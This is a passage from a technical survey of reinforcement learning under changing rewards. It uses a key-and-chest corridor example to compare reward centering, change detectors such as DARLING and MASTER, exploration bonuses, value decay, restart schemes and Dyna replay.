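The estimate of $\bar r$ appears in every error, so changing it immediately changes the error at the key. If the chest is empty and the agent lowers its estimate from 0.1 to 0.05, every error rises by 0.05, because a step without reward is now closer to the estimated average. If the agent's route also includes a second corridor that ends in a pile of coins, the errors there rise by 0.05 too, although the coins are worth as much as before. The shift therefore doesn't show which subgoal has lost value. It also pushes all values in the same direction, so it doesn't by itself raise the value of the coins relative to the key. The agent still has to learn the differences between values through the usual updates.

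Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, applied the idea to discounted values. They split each value into a constant $r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, where $r(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward, and a remainder that depends on the state. In the loop with $\gamma = 0.99$, the full value is 9.55 just before the agent picks up the key and 10.46 just before it opens the chest. The constant, 10, makes up nearly all of both. When the chest stops giving reward, the agent can correct this large common part by revising one number, its estimate of the average reward. If it moves the estimate 1% of the way towards each new reward, the estimate gets halfway to the new average in 69 steps, or about seven loops. But the agent's choice of actions depends only on the small remainder.

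*Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows in an experiment that the part common to all values matters little for choice. On a task with two loops, the paper's Differential Q-learning settled on values that were all off by the same constant, and a centered variant removed the offset. Naik and colleagues added constants between $-8$ and 8 to every reward in a queueing task. Ordinary Q-learning, a one-step method that learns the values of actions, behaved very differently depending on the constant, but with centering it learned about equally well in every version. This change is much easier to handle than one chest going empty, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends.

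Centering also helps in larger systems. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested it with several deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. Estimating the average reward from prediction errors improved performance on many tasks without hurting it on the others, and worked better than using a moving average of past rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) warns that such estimates can become unstable in deep networks, depending on how the agent computes the error.

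It is less clear that the average-reward form is inherently faster. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* compared it mathematically with discounted learning for values that are weighted sums of features, and found that the two behave similarly even early in learning if the discounted method has a suitably scaled constant feature to represent the common part. Centering also doesn't apply directly to the original corridor, because its episodes end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Subtracting the average turns every reward into 0, so reaching the goal sooner no longer earns the agent more reward.

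### When the correction stops

All the delays so far assume a constant step size. Many algorithms shrink it over time so that the estimates settle down, often to $1/t$ on the $t$-th visit, which makes each estimate a plain average of all its past targets. If the chest goes empty after 1,000 episodes, the estimate at $k = 1$ then needs another 1,000 to get halfway to its new value. The estimate at the key needs about 15.8 million. Each extra step of distance multiplies the wait by roughly 2.7, so the delay grows exponentially with distance. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves a similar result for discounted tasks. With step sizes of $1/t$, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. With $1/t^\omega$, for $\omega$ between ½ and 1, it grows only polynomially.

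With a step size of $1/t$, the correction eventually finishes. If the step size shrinks faster than that, the correction can stop partway. Suppose the step size is 0.1 when the chest goes empty and falls by a tenth after every episode. No matter how many episodes follow, the estimate at $k = 1$ completes only 64% of its correction, and the key's estimate completes less than a millionth. If the designer switches learning off, none of the estimates change.

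The process also stops when the agent switches to the coin, which happens after 97 walks with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1. The agent's estimates then stay at 0.49 at the key, 0.36 one step later, 0.03 at $k = 5$ and almost exactly 0 at the chest. Sutton and Barto note that Q-learning is guaranteed to find the correct values only if the agent keeps updating every combination of state and action.

Occasional exploration keeps the correction going, but slowly. Suppose the agent picks at random between the key and the coin on one day in ten, so that it takes the key on 5% of days. The key's estimate falls from 0.49 to 0.1 after 43 more walks, which take about 860 days at that rate.

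## What detectors watch in multi-step tasks and what they miss

The prediction error at the key is a poor signal for a change detector because it is small and arrives late. A detector can instead test the rewards and transitions at each step, the total reward of an episode, or the values an agent would learn from the data before and after a suspected change.

### A separate test for every state, action and step

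DARLING, by Gerogiannis and colleagues, tests each step directly. It controls when a learner designed for unchanging tasks restarts, without changing the learner's update rule.

For every combination of state, action and step, DARLING keeps a list of the rewards received there. It also keeps one list per possible next state, adding a 1 if the action led to that state and a 0 otherwise. The average of each of these lists estimates a transition probability, so a change in the transition rule changes the averages. DARLING can therefore run the GLR test on both kinds of list.

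One of the paper's test tasks, NRoom, is a chain of five rooms with 84 grid cells, four moves and 18 steps per episode. For this task, DARLING needs 6,048 reward lists and 508,032 next-state lists, and each episode adds to only 18 of the reward lists.

In the corridor, emptying the chest changes only the list for the reward of opening the chest at step ten. When the test on that list raises an alarm, DARLING resets all the learner's estimates and empties all the lists. It doesn't use the alarm's location to work out which estimates depended on the chest. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) criticizes an earlier restart method for this kind of complete forgetting.

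### What the guarantee assumes

DARLING fills its lists only in its probing episodes, so random actions have to reach the place where the change happened. Gerogiannis and colleagues assume that in a probing episode the agent is in any given state at any given step with probability at least $p_m > 0$. With $A$ actions to choose from, each list then gets a new entry with probability at least $p_m/A$ per probing episode. The corridor violates the first assumption as stated, since the agent can't be at the chest on its first step, but the assumption still makes sense if it covers only the states that can occur at each step. Gerogiannis and colleagues also assume that changes are far enough apart for the lists to fill up in between.

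Under these assumptions, DARLING's regret over $T$ episodes grows at most as

$$\sqrt{S A H^3 N_T T},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $N_T$ the number of changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. RestartQ-UCB, an earlier method that restarts on a schedule, has a bound that grows as $T^{2/3}$ and needs to know the number of changes in advance.

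The rewards never change in the tasks used to prove the lower bound. The agent walks down a branching tree and ends in a good or a bad final state. At one branch tip, one action leads to the good state slightly more often than the others, and a change can move this advantage to another tip. An agent that monitored only the reward in each state would never detect this change.

Under both bounds, doubling the number of steps multiplies the worst-case regret by about 2.8. For the upper bound, this assumes that $p_m$ stays constant, but $p_m$ can shrink exponentially as episodes get longer, so the factor may understate how much harder long episodes are.

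### The cost of looking far away

Suppose the corridor offers five actions at every step and only one of them is right. A wrong action ends the episode, so the agent has to get all ten right to open the chest. A random sequence does this once in $5^{10}$ episodes, or about 9.8 million. In the bandit example, the GLR test needed 43 new rewards to detect a drop from 0.8 to 0.4. Here are the average numbers of probing episodes needed to collect 43 samples of the right action at different steps:

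| Step from the start | One sample per | Probing episodes for 43 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 215 |
| 3 | 125 | 5,375 |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 134,000 |
| 7 | 78,125 | about 3.4 million |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | about 420 million |

These numbers include only the probing episodes. If one episode in a hundred is for probing, detecting the change at the chest takes about 42 billion episodes in total.

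The delay in noticing the change by random probing depends on how far the changed reward is from the start of the episode. The delay in updating an estimate through step-by-step learning depends on how far that estimate is from the reward, and with a fixed step size it grows only in proportion to that distance. So in this task, noticing the change takes much longer than updating the earlier estimates.

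The wait is especially frustrating because an agent that has learned the right sequence opens the chest in every ordinary episode. After 43 such episodes it has 43 new rewards, but DARLING doesn't test them because its proof requires the test data to be independent of the learner's data.

A less strict design could test the ordinary rewards for changes along the agent's usual route and probe everywhere else. Probing could also be less random. An agent that followed the nine steps it knows and randomized only the tenth action would collect its 43 samples in about 215 episodes. To probe every state this way, though, it would need to know how to reach each one.

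### Ten benchmarks, and how often the alarm could go off

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DARLING on ten tasks over 50,000 episodes each. In five, the learner could store every value in a table, and in the other five, rewards and transitions were weighted sums of known features. Abrupt changes came about every 76, 660 or 5,700 episodes on average, depending on the setting. DARLING collected the most reward on every task with abrupt changes and also did well when the changes were gradual, even though almost all of these experiments violated the assumptions behind its guarantee.

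The table-based tasks include a pair of combination locks, which resemble the corridor. The agent's first action takes it into one of the two locks, and after that a wrong action sends it to a state with a small steady reward. One lock gives a reward of 1 at the end and the other gives 0.25, and each change swaps these rewards. The value of the first action therefore depends on a reward at the far end of the lock.

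These locks are only five steps long, with two actions per step, so a random sequence opens a particular lock about once in 32 episodes. The feature-based tasks include a lock with ten steps and seven actions, but it has only 15 states, and a wrong action doesn't end the attempt because other states can lead back to the right chain. Both kinds of lock are much easier to probe than the corridor with five actions.

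It is also unclear how much of DARLING's success came from detecting changes. The paper sets the share of probing episodes before the first restart to

$$q = \frac{\sqrt{SAH}}{2\sqrt{T}\,(\ln T)^2}$$

for table-based tasks. With $S = 10$, $A = 2$, $H = 5$ and $T = 50{,}000$, that is one episode in 5,236, so a full run of the short locks contains ten probing episodes. A list gains at most one entry per episode, and the GLR statistic for $n$ rewards between 0 and 1 can't exceed $n \ln 2$. The experiments used a threshold of $\ln(n^{1.5}\sqrt{T})$, which is out of reach until $n = 14$. With only ten probing episodes, no list can raise an alarm.

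The same calculation gives 11 probing episodes for DeepSea, another five-step task. For the feature-based tasks, the formula replaces $SAH$ with the number of features, 10 or 12, which gives four probing episodes per run. Unless the experiments probed more often than the published formula implies, DARLING can't have raised an alarm on any of these seven tasks. Its lead there would then come from the underlying learner. The paper also reports that the choice of what to probe had very little effect on the feature-based tasks, which fits this explanation.

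### Testing total reward

MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) compares the total reward the agent expects with the total it receives, without looking at individual steps. It treats a whole policy much like one arm of a bandit, so it doesn't need a list for each state and action. However, a drop in the total doesn't show which step caused it.

MASTER runs several copies of a learner over periods of different lengths, of which only one is active at a time. Each copy provides an optimistic estimate of the best reward available. One test raises an alarm if a copy earns much more than a recent estimate, which suggests that something has improved. The other raises an alarm if the average reward since the start of the current block falls far below the estimates. For a block of $n$ steps, the required shortfall is at least

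$$\frac{18\,(\log_2 T + 1)\ln(T/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error.

In a run of a million steps, the threshold for this test is at least 5.2, even for a block as long as the whole run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't fall short by more than 1, and the test can't raise an alarm. The other test's threshold is three times as high. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, prove that a run needs at least 1.24 billion steps before both tests can raise an alarm. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like a method that restarts at random.

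The requirement is even higher in multi-step tasks. In the DARLING paper, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER needs at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes in the table-based tasks before its detector could go off. At 0.83 milliseconds per episode, which is DARLING's speed on these tasks, that would take about 380 million years.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. At the start of each block, MASTER randomly schedules when its copies will run. The proof calculates the probability that a copy starts at a certain moment, given that the block is still going, but it uses the probability set by the original schedule. That is wrong because a block ends early when a test raises an alarm, which depends on which copies have run, so knowing that the block is still going changes the probability. They show that dropping the condition doesn't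 repair the calculation, and they doubt there is an easy fix.

### Comparing values before and after

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, test the action values themselves. An optimal action value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and the best actions afterwards. Their method works on stored records, for example from $N$ people observed over $T$ time steps. It cuts the records at a possible change time $u$, estimates the optimal action values separately from the two parts and measures how far apart they are. One version of the statistic is

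$$\max_u \; \frac{\sqrt{u(T-u)}}{T} \cdot \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\left|\hat Q_{\text{before}}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) - \hat Q_{\text{after}}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right|.$$

The square root gives less weight to cuts near either end, where one part has little data. Another version takes the largest difference over all states and actions, scaled by its uncertainty.

This test handles distance much better than a test on prediction errors. The method estimates values by going through the same records repeatedly and applying the Bellman equation each time. In the corridor, ten passes over the post-change records carry the 0 from the chest back to the key. The estimate at the key is then 1 before the cut and 0 after it, the same difference as at the chest. An online learner needs 97 new episodes to carry half of that correction to the key.

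To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, Li and colleagues multiply the prediction errors in the records by random numbers with an average of 0 and recalculate the statistic. They repeat this 2,000 times in their simulations and report a change if fewer than 5% of the results exceed the original statistic.

The test needs a lot of data that covers the relevant states and actions well. The theory also assumes that the best action is clearly better than the second best in every state. In the main simulations, Li and colleagues used 25 or 100 records of 100 steps each. Each state was a single number, and the agent chose between two actions at random. The test kept false alarms close to the intended 5% and detected changes more reliably with 100 records than with 25. In a simulation with more complex states, it raised too many false alarms when the data began right at the change.

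Li and colleagues also applied it to a study of medical interns in the United States. Each week, a phone app randomly sent an intern either suggestions to be more active or nothing, and the reward was the intern's average daily step count. They looked for changes in the first 22 weeks, learned a policy for sending the suggestions and estimated its results on the last four weeks.

For the 141 interns in emergency medicine, the test found a change. A policy learned only from later data had an estimated value of 8,237 steps a day, compared with 8,108 for one learned from all the data. For the 211 interns in pediatrics, discarding the older data lowered the estimate from 7,925 to 7,883. There were probably two changes, and the second seems to have largely reversed the first, so much of the discarded data was still useful.

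### A key that is no longer needed

Some changes matter to the agent but don't affect any reward it receives. Suppose picking up the key gives a reward of $-0.2$, and the key opens a door in front of the chest. The chest still gives a reward of 1, so the agent receives a total of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ on each walk. Then the lock breaks, and the door opens without the key. The agent doesn't know this, so it keeps picking up the key and receiving 0.8.

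| | Before the lock breaks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward with the key | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total reward without the key | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution of the key | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Stored value of picking it up | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stored value of leaving it | 0 | 0 |

The stored value of picking up the key still exactly predicts the total reward that will follow. The prediction error when the agent picks up the key is $-0.2 + 1 - 0.8 = 0$, and the errors at all later steps are also 0. But the key's contribution, which is the total reward with the key minus the total without it, has fallen from 0.8 to −0.2, so the key now makes the agent worse off.

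The only outdated estimates are those for walks without the key, and the agent no longer takes such walks. A test on total reward would detect nothing, because the total is 0.8 every day. DARLING could detect the change in its next-state lists, since opening the door without the key now leads somewhere new, but only if the agent reached the door without the key during probing episodes. The test on optimal action values would also need such walks in its records.

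Occasional exploration would eventually correct the estimates. Suppose the agent leaves the key on one day in twenty and then walks on to the chest, again taking ten steps in total. With one-step learning and $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of leaving the key rises above 0.8 after 124 of these walks, or nearly 2,500 days.

### The shortcut maze

*Worksheet 9* (2019) reproduces an experiment from Sutton and Barto's textbook that has the same problem. An agent in a maze learns to reach a goal by going around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shorter path on the right. The old route is unchanged and, as with the key, still gives the same reward.

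The agent uses Dyna-Q, which learns a model of the maze and updates its values from both real steps and steps simulated in that model. It never found the shortcut. Its model still had a barrier where the opening now was, so more planning only made the agent more likely to go left. Random exploration was unlikely to help because the agent needed many exploratory moves in a row. For example, if an agent with four possible moves picks one at random on a tenth of its steps, the probability of making five particular exploratory moves in a row is $0.025^5$, or about one in 100 million.

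The remedy is to give the agent a reason to try actions it has neglected. In Dyna-Q+, simulated steps use a reward of

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action and $\kappa$ sets the size of the bonus. This is the form in the lecture slides by Machado. The bonus affects distant decisions because planning carries it back like any other reward. Several neglected actions in a row can thus make a whole route attractive from its first step.

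Sutton ran an early version of this experiment in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, and only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut. In a companion experiment, Sutton blocked the short path and opened a longer one. The agent stopped receiving reward, and Dyna-Q found the new path after about 800 steps, with or without the bonus. Planning was enough when the old route failed, but the agent needed the bonus to discover a better route while the old one still worked.

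In the corridor with the broken lock, a bonus with $\kappa = 0.01$ would work quickly. Suppose the agent plans until its values settle. At the start of a day, the bonuses on the usual route add up to about 0.22, because the agent took all those actions within the last ten steps, so that route looks worth 1.02. The bonuses on the route without the key keep growing and exceed 1.02 after 11 days. The agent then leaves the key behind, finds that the door opens and corrects its model after one walk.

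If the lock had not broken, the agent would still make this test every 11 days and collect nothing on those days, losing about 9% of its reward. With $\kappa = 0.001$, it would lose only about 0.15%, but it would wait around 680 days between tests. Sutton saw the same trade-off in the maze. Before the shortcut opened, the agent with the bonus collected reward slightly more slowly than the one without it, and Sutton notes that the agent with the bonus would eventually do worse in a maze that never changed.

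The best size for the bonus depends on how often the world changes, which the agent usually doesn't know. Sutton suggests using another learning process to adjust the size. Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, instead derive bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty about the world. They compare their approach with Dyna in mazes with movable barriers.

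## Forgetting and restarts applied to multi-step values

In a bandit, an agent that discards its old rewards also discards its old value estimate, because the estimate is the average of those rewards. In the corridor, this holds only at the chest. The estimate at the key is an average of other estimates, which may still include rewards the agent has already discarded at the chest.

### A window on a chain

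Suppose every state in the corridor uses a sliding window, so its estimate is the average of its last $W$ targets. Each target is the reward for that step plus the stored value of the next state. With $W = 19$, the estimate at the chest is exactly as noisy as with a step size of 0.1, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

The window at the chest contains only rewards. On the 19th day after the chest goes empty, the last old reward drops out and the estimate reaches 0. The window at $k = 2$ then contains the chest's last 19 estimates, most of which are averages that still include old rewards, so it takes another 19 days to clear. Each further step adds one more window, so an old reward can affect the estimate at distance $k$ for $kW$ episodes, where $W$ is the window length.

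The share of the correction that has arrived after $m$ episodes is now

$$c_k(m) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W} c_{k-1}(m-j),$$

where $c_0$ is 1 from the change onwards and 0 before it. Dice follow the same equation: $c_k(m)$ is the probability that $k$ dice with $W$ faces add up to at most $m$. A 19-sided die averages 10, so ten of them average 100.

| Distance | Episodes for half the correction | For nine tenths | For all of it |
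|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 66 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 122 | 190 |

With a constant step size of 0.1, the key's estimate took 97 episodes to make half the correction and 140 to make nine tenths of it. The window is therefore no faster at first, though it does complete the correction. With a window of 5, the key's estimate would take 30 episodes to make half the correction and 50 to make all of it, but the noise in the chest's estimate would roughly double.

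*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) describes a real method with a similar problem. Delayed Q-learning leaves a value unchanged for a fixed number of visits, then replaces it with the average of those experiences. If each block lasts 19 visits and the chest goes empty at the start of one, the key's value would stay at 1 for 189 episodes and drop to 0 in the 190th.

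### Discarding the data and recomputing the values

The delay comes from averaging stored values that are out of date. An agent can avoid it by applying the window to its record of rewards and transitions, then recomputing all its values from what remains. If the agent in the corridor did this every day with a window of 19 episodes, the key's estimate would always equal the chest's. Both would be half corrected after 10 episodes and fully corrected after 19, whereas the key's estimate would otherwise take 100 and 190.

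Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use this approach for tasks that never end. Their algorithm estimates rewards and transitions from the last $W$ time steps and plans with the most favourable model that fits those estimates. It replans at least once every $W$ steps.

Cheung and colleagues also found a danger in windowing transitions. In their example, the agent can always move between two states in a single step, but the action that does so changes over time. By bad luck, the agent mostly tries each action while it has no effect. With a window of 100 steps, the best action then appears to succeed only once in 26 attempts, so the other state looks about 26 steps away. They therefore let the planner consider models that differ from the windowed data by more than ordinary sampling error would justify.

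*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) gives older data less weight instead of using a window, and fits the values to the weighted data. If the weights shrank by a tenth per episode and the agent recomputed every value, the estimates for the key and the chest would both get halfway to their new values in 7 episodes.

In *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), Zhou, Chen and colleagues use all the data since the last scheduled restart. Before each episode, their algorithm recomputes the values from the last step back to the first. One line of the pseudocode uses the previous episode's values, which would add a delay of one episode per step, but the proofs use the new ones. They warn that simply applying bandit methods to multi-step tasks gives regret bounds that grow exponentially with episode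 length.

### Letting stored values fade

A forgetting rule can also act on the stored values themselves. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, add a second update to ordinary learning. The agent picks states at random, whether or not it has visited them recently, and moves their values towards a baseline $b$:

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\hat Q(s,a) + \eta\, b.$$

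Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ sets the speed of forgetting. The update can change the key's value as easily as the chest's, but it contains no information about the chest's current reward.

Forgetting can help with values that the agent has stopped updating. In the earlier example, the key's estimate stuck at 0.49 once the agent switched to the coin. With $b = 0$ and a decay of 1% per episode, the estimate would fall below 0.1 after 159 episodes, much sooner than the 860 days that occasional exploration needed. The decay moves the estimate in the right direction only because the chest is empty, and would lower it just as fast if someone had refilled the chest.

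Decay lowers the values of subgoals that the agent still uses, and the error grows with distance from the reward. Suppose the chest is still full, the agent walks the corridor daily with $\alpha = 0.1$, and every value decays by 1% per day. The estimate at the chest settles at 0.92 instead of 1. The preceding state's estimate moves toward this reduced value and also decays, and so on back to the key, whose estimate settles at about 0.4. A faster decay would clear stale values sooner but increase this error.

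Störck and colleagues tested the rule with two standard deep learning algorithms on six changing tasks, three of which involved changes in reward. The rule increased the average reward on all six tasks and outperformed periodic resets of the neural network on each, although the reset agents kept their old experiences in memory and so partly relearned from outdated data. It had the best average rank of the methods tested, but its lead over the runner-up was not statistically significant. With a high baseline, the rule encourages exploration, much like the bonus in Dyna-Q+.

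### Resetting every value to its maximum

RestartQ-UCB, from *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), erases its stored values on a schedule. It divides the run into epochs and starts each one by setting every value to the largest total reward that could follow. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value at distance $k$ is reset to $k$, which is 1 at the chest and 10 at the key.

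From there, values can only fall until the next restart. The algorithm groups the visits to each state and action into stages. At the end of a stage, it averages that stage's targets and replaces the stored value with the average if the average is lower. In the full algorithm, the average also includes a bonus for uncertainty, but the calculations below leave out this bonus.

The first stage lasts $H$ visits, and each later stage is longer by a factor of about $1 + 1/H$. These lengths are based on a step size that Jin and colleagues introduced for stable tasks, $(H+1)/(H+t)$ on the $t$-th visit, which gives recent targets more weight than a plain average does. When a chest goes empty after 1,000 episodes, the key's value takes about 1,400 more episodes to move halfway to its new value with this step size, compared with 15.8 million with a plain average.

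Suppose RestartQ-UCB restarts just as the chest goes empty, and the agent then walks the corridor every day. During the first stage of ten walks, the chest gives only zeros, so its value drops to 0. Every other state averages the next state's still-inflated value, so its own value drops by just 1. The same thing happens in each later stage:

| Walks since the restart | Chest, $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=5$ | Key, $k=10$ |
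|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 145 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The key takes 145 walks to reach its correct value. If the chest went empty after about 960 visits with no restart, the stages would be much longer by then, and the key would need about 1,470 more walks. For this algorithm, starting again therefore takes fewer walks than updating the old values. But with ordinary one-step learning at $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent comes to prefer the coin after only 97 walks.

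The restart also erases the agent's estimate of the coin's value, even though that value hasn't changed. Before the restart, the agent had stored 1 for the key and 0.5 for the coin. Afterwards it has 10 for both, so its estimates no longer distinguish them. Even if the algorithm knows that taking the coin ends the episode, the agent needs to take it ten times to relearn its value.

Restarting wastes more episodes when each step has more alternatives. In the corridor with five actions per step, there are 40 wrong actions, each of which ends the episode. After a restart, the agent has to try at least 36 of them ten times each, which wastes at least 360 episodes even if the chest is still full. The full reset in DARLING, by Gerogiannis and colleagues, wastes as many episodes but happens only after an alarm.

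Improvements have to wait for the next restart, because values can't rise in between. If the chest is refilled in the middle of an epoch, the key's value stays at 0. Restarting more often shortens this wait but leaves less time to use what the agent has relearned. Mao and colleagues balance the two by setting the number of epochs to

$$D = S^{-1/3} A^{-1/3} \Delta^{2/3} H^{-2/3} T^{1/3},$$

where $T$ counts steps rather than episodes and $\Delta$ is the total amount of change in rewards and transitions over the run. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and $\Delta = 1$, an epoch lasts about 2,700 episodes. A second version, Double-Restart Q-UCB, doesn't need to know $\Delta$. It treats possible restart schedules as the arms of a bandit and learns which works best, at the price of a worse regret bound.

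Distance also matters in the proofs. The algorithm relies on stored values staying at or above the true ones, so that a good action never looks worse than it is. If the designer doesn't know how much the task will change within each epoch, the stored values can fall below the true ones. Mao and colleagues show that the possible shortfall grows in proportion to $k$, so it is ten times as large at the key as at the chest.

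Restarts still helped in simulations. On a combination lock with abrupt changes, RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, averaged over 30 runs. On a lock with ten steps and seven actions, Zhou and colleagues' restarting method collected far more reward than the version that never restarted.

### Resetting less, and at better times

Nonaka and colleagues tried to reduce the waste in RestartQ-UCB in three ways. They call them partial, adaptive and selective restarts.

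#### Partial restarts

A partial restart raises each value only as far as the true value could have moved. Write $Q^*_{h,m}(s,a)$ for the optimal value of an action at step $h$ in episode $m$. Nonaka and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that for any two episodes $m$ and $n$,

$$\left|Q^*_{h,m}(s,a) - Q^*_{h,n}(s,a)\right| \le \Delta_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_p\, Q_{\max}.$$

Here $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$ are the total changes in rewards and transition probabilities. $Q_{\max}$ is the smaller of the two episodes' largest optimal values over all later steps. The earlier bound from Mao and colleagues had $H$ in place of $\tfrac{1}{2}Q_{\max}$, so the new one is much tighter when rewards are rare.

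In the corridor, a single reward changes by 1, so the bound is 1 at every distance. A partial restart raises the key's value from 1 to 2, rather than to 10, and raises the value of each wrong action from 0 to 1. If the chest is still full, the values of the right actions never fall below 1, so the agent has little reason to try the wrong ones again. This avoids most of the 360 wasted episodes.

If the chest is empty, though, the partial restart doesn't correct the key's value any sooner. The correction still moves back one state per stage, and the key's value still takes 145 walks to reach 0.

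The designer also has to know $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_p$. Nonaka and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and note that guessing high to be safe makes a partial restart behave much like a full one.

#### Adaptive restarts

An adaptive restart depends on the total reward per episode. The algorithm first measures how many episodes the agent needed to learn the task and uses that number as its window. It then compares the reward in the latest window, $r_C$, with the reward in the first window, $r_L$, when the agent was still learning, and with the best window so far, $r_B$. With enough time left for $n$ more windows, it restarts if

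$$n\, r_C < r_L + (n-1)\, r_B.$$

The left side is the estimated future reward without a restart. The right side is the estimate with a restart, assuming one window of relearning followed by a return to the best past performance.

For example, suppose the window is 100 episodes, $r_L = 50$ and $r_B = 100$. With ten windows left, the algorithm restarts once $r_C$ falls below 95, which takes six days with an empty chest. With two windows left, it waits until $r_C$ falls below 75, because there is less time to make up the reward lost while relearning. The estimate is too optimistic here, since the best remaining option is the coin and no restart will bring back the old reward.

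Nonaka and colleagues point out that the method can detect only changes that lower the agent's rate of reward. It would therefore never restart in the example with the broken lock.

#### Selective restarts

A selective restart changes earlier values directly. The algorithm records which steps led to which states. Each time the agent takes an action, the algorithm compares the new target, meaning the reward plus the next state's value, with the target from the previous visit. If the difference meets a certain condition, it goes back along the recorded steps and adjusts the value at each earlier step $h'$ by

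$$\pm\,\frac{\gamma}{H-h'}\,\beta,$$

with the sign of the change in the target. Here $\beta$ is the bound from Lemma 1, and $\gamma$ is not a discount factor but a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger for actions with higher stored values.

In the corridor, $H - h'$ equals $k - 1$. Suppose the adjustment happens on the first day with an empty chest. At $k = 2$, only one action is available, so $\gamma = 1$ and the value drops from 1 to 0 at once. At the key, where the agent can also choose the coin, $\gamma$ is about 0.62, so the value falls by $0.62/9 \approx 0.07$, to 0.93. This is a small part of the full correction, but one-step learning would not change the key's value at all on that day.

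The paper is inconsistent about the condition. In the main text, the adjustment occurs when $\beta$ is larger than the difference between the targets, but in the pseudocode it occurs when the difference is at least $\beta$. The pseudocode makes more sense as a test for change, because under the main text's rule small random fluctuations would cause adjustments and large changes would not.

Even the pseudocode can miss changes in reward. In the corridor, the target at the chest falls by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, so the condition is only just met. If the chest were emptied and later refilled, the total change would be 2, and neither event would be large enough to cause an adjustment.

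#### Results on two tasks

Nonaka and colleagues tested these methods on randomly generated tasks and on a pair of combination locks, with five runs per setting. Both kinds of task had five actions and only five steps per episode, so the experiments provide little evidence about long distances. On the locks with abrupt changes, the two final rewards swapped every 1,001 episodes.

| Method | Task | Reduction in regret compared with RestartQ-UCB |
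|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Random tasks | 74% |
| Adaptive and partial restarts | Locks, abrupt changes | 45% |
| Selective restarts | Locks, abrupt changes | 91% |

They attribute the large difference on the random tasks to RestartQ-UCB restarting very often, usually when its current policy was still good. Much of that gain therefore came from keeping correct values rather than correcting stale ones faster.

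The 91% is also hard to interpret, because the selective method used a different base algorithm, RandomizedQ, which updates its values at every step instead of once per stage. The experiments didn't include RandomizedQ without selective restarts, so some or most of the improvement may come from faster ordinary learning.

Selective restarts also did best early on. On the locks with abrupt changes, their regret was still close to zero at episode 7,500, but in general the method began to drift from the best policy after several thousand episodes. Nonaka and colleagues describe the size of the adjustment as a heuristic without a proof, and suggest revising both the formula and the condition that triggers the adjustment.

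## Recomputing distant values from a model of the task

The selective restart from Nonaka and colleagues sends an adjustment back along recorded steps, but its size is a guess. An agent that also records the reward at each step can calculate the right size. Once it has recorded that the chest is empty, it can revise the key's value without walking the corridor again.

### Dyna

Sutton's Dyna, the method from the shortcut maze, keeps both stored values and a model. In the corridor the model is a list of ten entries, one per state, each holding the last reward received there and the state that came next. After every real step, the agent does three things:

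1. It updates the value of the state it has just left, using the prediction error.
2. It writes the reward and the next state into the model.
3. It picks some states from the model at random and updates each one as if it had just taken the recorded step again.

The third step is a form of replay. On the first day with an empty chest, the model's entry for opening the chest changes from 1 to 0. If the agent then happens to pick the state at $k = 1$, the simulated step gives a reward of 0 and the value there falls. Rewards in this corridor are deterministic, so a simulated update can safely use a step size of 1, which takes the value straight to 0.

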